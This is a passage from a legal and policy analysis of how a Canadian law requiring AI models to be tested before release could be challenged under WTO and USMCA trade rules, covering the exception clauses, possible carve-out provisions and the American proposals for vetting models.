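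The United States lost *US – Gambling* at the second stage. An American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take bets online, and the United States could not show that its ban treated foreign and domestic companies alike. It did not change its laws to comply, and in 2007 arbitrators let Antigua and Barbuda, which had brought the case, retaliate by up to US$21 million a year. A single exemption for a domestic industry can therefore cause a measure to fail even after it has passed the necessity test. Canada would run that risk if it exempted a model built with federal money, or if it evaluated Canadian models in three weeks but took the full 60 days for American ones.

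If part two is written and applied neutrally, it has a good chance of being justified under the general exceptions, because it restricts only models with a demonstrated dangerous ability. Part one has a weaker defence, because it delays many models that will turn out to be harmless.

### The security exceptions

GATT lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in situations involving nuclear materials, supplies for the military, or "war or other emergency in international relations".

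For decades governments disagreed about whether a panel could review a national security claim. *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first ruling on the question. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Central Asia, and argued that the panel had no power to examine its reasons. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It let Russia judge what its security required, as long as Russia acted in good faith and the measures had a plausible connection to the emergency. The panel ruled for Russia because of the armed conflict between the two countries.

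The United States lost on the same question in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each challenged its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, which it had justified on national security grounds. The United States argued that only it could judge its security, and pointed to a worldwide glut of metal. The panels found that an emergency in international relations had to be comparable in gravity to war, and that the glut did not qualify. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

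Under these rulings, Canada would have difficulty relying on the security exception at the WTO, because a lasting concern that someone might misuse AI is not an emergency between states and a public chatbot is not a military supply. Canada could invoke the exception if a hostile government were using a particular model against it, but that would justify an emergency order more readily than a permanent testing law.

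Article 32.2 of the USMCA is much wider. It lets a government apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect "its own essential security interests", and does not limit this to listed situations. Global Affairs Canada's *Exceptions and general provisions chapter summary* refers to "necessary measures" and leaves out the words "it considers". Those words matter most, because under them Canada would not have to prove to a USMCA panel that a milder law would fail. A panel might still ask whether Canada was acting in good faith, but a law against AI-assisted biological weapons should pass that test easily.

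American officials would also struggle to object, having argued for years that each state alone may judge its security. But to use the exception, Canada would have to declare that products from its closest ally threaten its essential security, which would make it harder to complain when the United States uses the same reasoning against Canadian steel. And the United States could avoid Article 32.2 by taking its complaint to the WTO.

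Winning a dispute would not settle the matter either. *The USMCA Review Needs To Address the National Security Loophole* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025) notes that a panel victory against American security tariffs would let Canada retaliate lawfully but would not remove the tariffs.

### Adding an exemption copied from NAFTA

Suppose Canada persuades the United States to add a clause modelled on the USMCA's version of the cultural exemption. Under this clause, the agreement "does not apply" to a Canadian AI safety measure, but the United States may respond with measures of equivalent commercial effect.

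With a carve-out, the USMCA's articles on digital products and source code would no longer apply to the law, nor would its duties on services and investment. Canada would therefore need no exception, and the gap in the investment chapter would close. Canada's WTO obligations would not change. The United States could still argue that part one of the law discriminates under GATS, or under GATT for models inside goods, as it did with magazines.

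The United States could retaliate only if the law would have breached the USMCA without the exemption. That test raises the same questions about likeness, thresholds and "specific" examinations, but the United States would answer them first. If the clause also copied Article 32.6's limits on panels, Canada would probably have no chance to show that the law complied with the USMCA even without the exemption.

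The exemption is a bad deal for a well-designed law, because the United States could retaliate at once against a measure that had a fair chance of surviving a panel. It is more useful to a government whose law would clearly fail, because the government may keep the law without breaching the agreement. Canada was in that position over culture in 1987.

The two countries could also dispute the size of the response. Suppose American developers release six large models a year in Canada, each with Canadian sales of C$10 million a month. A two-month delay to each would cost them C$120 million a year. Suppose the institute also refuses a licence to one model that would have earned C$300 million. The United States could claim C$420 million. Canada could answer that two thirds of the refused model's customers would buy an older model from the same company, which reduces that loss to C$100 million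 and the total to C$220 million. A panel would have to choose between these figures without knowing what customers would have done.

### Adding a clause copied from the prudential carve-out

A second clause could follow the GATS text on financial regulation. It might provide that nothing in the agreement prevents a government from taking measures for AI safety reasons, but that measures which breach the agreement must not be used to avoid its commitments.

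This clause gives the United States no special right to retaliate. It also replaces the hardest part of the general exceptions. If a panel followed the reading in *Argentina – Financial Services*, Canada would have to show a rational connection between the law and the danger, but it would not lose because a milder alternative existed. The 10²⁶ threshold is rough but should pass, because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. The law would be more vulnerable if Canada left the threshold unchanged for ten years while developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation.

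| Step in the dispute | No AI clause | Exemption copied from NAFTA | Clause copied from the prudential carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint at the WTO | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| USMCA duties on digital products, source code, services and investment | Apply | Do not apply | Apply, with a new defence |
| What Canada must show a USMCA panel | The law is necessary for a listed aim and does not discriminate arbitrarily | The law fits the definition | The law has a rational link to AI safety and does not serve to avoid commitments |
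| When the USMCA lets the United States retaliate | After it wins a ruling | At once, if the law would otherwise be a breach | After it wins a ruling |

The table describes only what the treaties allow. The United States could impose tariffs under its own laws in all three cases.

The prudential model suits this law better but gives Canada less certainty, because a panel would examine the law's purpose and could rule against it. Under the NAFTA model, Canada could keep the law as long as it accepted trade retaliation. Canada could also seek a similar clause at the WTO, but changing the WTO agreements would need the consent of far more governments than changing the USMCA.

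### Defining an AI safety measure

Either clause needs a definition, and copying the one in the cultural exemption would be a mistake. That definition lists lines of business, and the exemption covers any measure concerning them, whatever its purpose. If Canada wrote "a person engaged in the development, distribution or sale of AI models", the clause could exempt a ban on foreign chatbots or a levy on American developers to support Canadian ones, and no trading partner would agree to that.

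Defining the term by purpose alone has the opposite weakness, because almost any rule about AI has some safety argument behind it. A better definition would combine several conditions:

- The measure is an evaluation, an incident report, a security requirement or a restriction on release.
- It aims to reduce a listed serious harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of essential infrastructure.
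- It applies according to a model's abilities, or to a technical sign of them that the regulator reviews regularly.
- It makes no distinction by the nationality of the developer or the place of development.

These conditions can be applied to some likely disputes. A rule that models must run on Canadian servers fails the first condition. A duty to answer in French fails the second and should be treated as a cultural measure. A fee that covers the cost of an evaluation would count as part of the evaluation, but a fee set as a percentage of a developer's revenue would not. A ban on Chinese models fails the last condition, so Canada would have to defend it as a security measure.

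The clause would help even if it covered only neutral laws, because a neutral law can breach Article 19.16 or amount to discrimination because of the firms it happens to affect. For the same reason, the last condition should refer to what the law provides and how officials apply it. If it referred to which firms bear the cost, the United States could repeat its complaint about the threshold by arguing that the law falls outside the clause's definition.

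In a Brookings Institution paper, *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, Meltzer (2023) suggests further safeguards for trade agreements generally. Governments could promise to base AI rules on a risk assessment, as WTO members already do for food safety, and on international standards where these exist. Either promise would make a protectionist rule harder to defend, but the first also carries a danger for regulators. In 1998 the European Community lost a WTO case over its ban on hormone-treated beef, which its public strongly supported, because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. An AI clause could require the government to publish its reasons and evidence without allowing a panel to reassess the science.

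The text would probably need redrafting as the technology changes. Hsu (2025), in *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements*, treats the exceptions that negotiators write into source-code clauses as still changing because of generative AI. If the three governments could update a list of serious harms by joint decision, they would not have to reopen the treaty each time.

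### American proposals for approval before release

An American complaint in late 2026 would come from a government that is moving towards similar rules. In June, a presidential order invited developers to voluntarily give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The agencies would have 30 days to review a model but no power to approve or block its launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, an official said the administration had finalized its framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The plan would exempt cheaper open models, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. In September the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House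 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Proposals in Congress go further, but none has passed. On 23 July members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's office presents as a risk-based national framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, outlined on 19 November, would create "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", in the words of Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its two Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,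 2026).

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the proposals as they stood on 4 December:

| Bill | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary may block a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government may block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards |

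The MONITOR Act resembles part two of the Canadian law, but it would license advanced models generally, not only those found to be dangerous. The SAFE AI Act resembles part one but goes further, because the government would also test models that a company uses only internally. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary reviews have become hard to refuse.

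The United States could still bring a complaint, since a government may challenge abroad a rule that it applies at home, but its own policies would weaken the case. American lawyers would struggle to argue that testing before release is unnecessary while their own government was doing it. The exemption for cheaper open models also shows that the United States distinguishes between developers by size and cost, much as a computing threshold does. If Congress put evaluators inside companies, the objection to a Canadian institute seeing weights and code would be much less persuasive.

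The United States could also use its own testing to argue that the Canadian evaluation is redundant. The TBT Agreement asks members to accept one another's test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that these give equal assurance. For services, the United States could offer its own evaluation as the less trade-restrictive alternative under the general exceptions, and ask why Canada needs 60 days when the American evaluation takes 30. As long as the American framework is voluntary and unpublished, Canada can reply that it cannot know what the tests cover. It could no longer say this if the United States published a standard with legal force. Canada would then do well to accept American results and test only for dangers that they leave out. It would probably have some time to prepare, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

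An American licence would bind Canadian and Mexican developers who wanted American customers, so the United States would then need its own defence under the USMCA if either country complained. A clause protecting all three countries' rules would therefore be easier to negotiate than one for Canada alone.

Canada has an opportunity to negotiate because the United States declined to extend the agreement in July, which started a series of annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). CCIA (2025) wanted as few changes as possible to the digital trade chapter but said it would support dedicated provisions on AI. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible outcome, and had found no published American or Mexican proposal for the chapter. If the developers' lobby writes the first draft of such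 a letter, it will probably extend the source-code ban to weights, which would remove the strongest part of Canada's current position.
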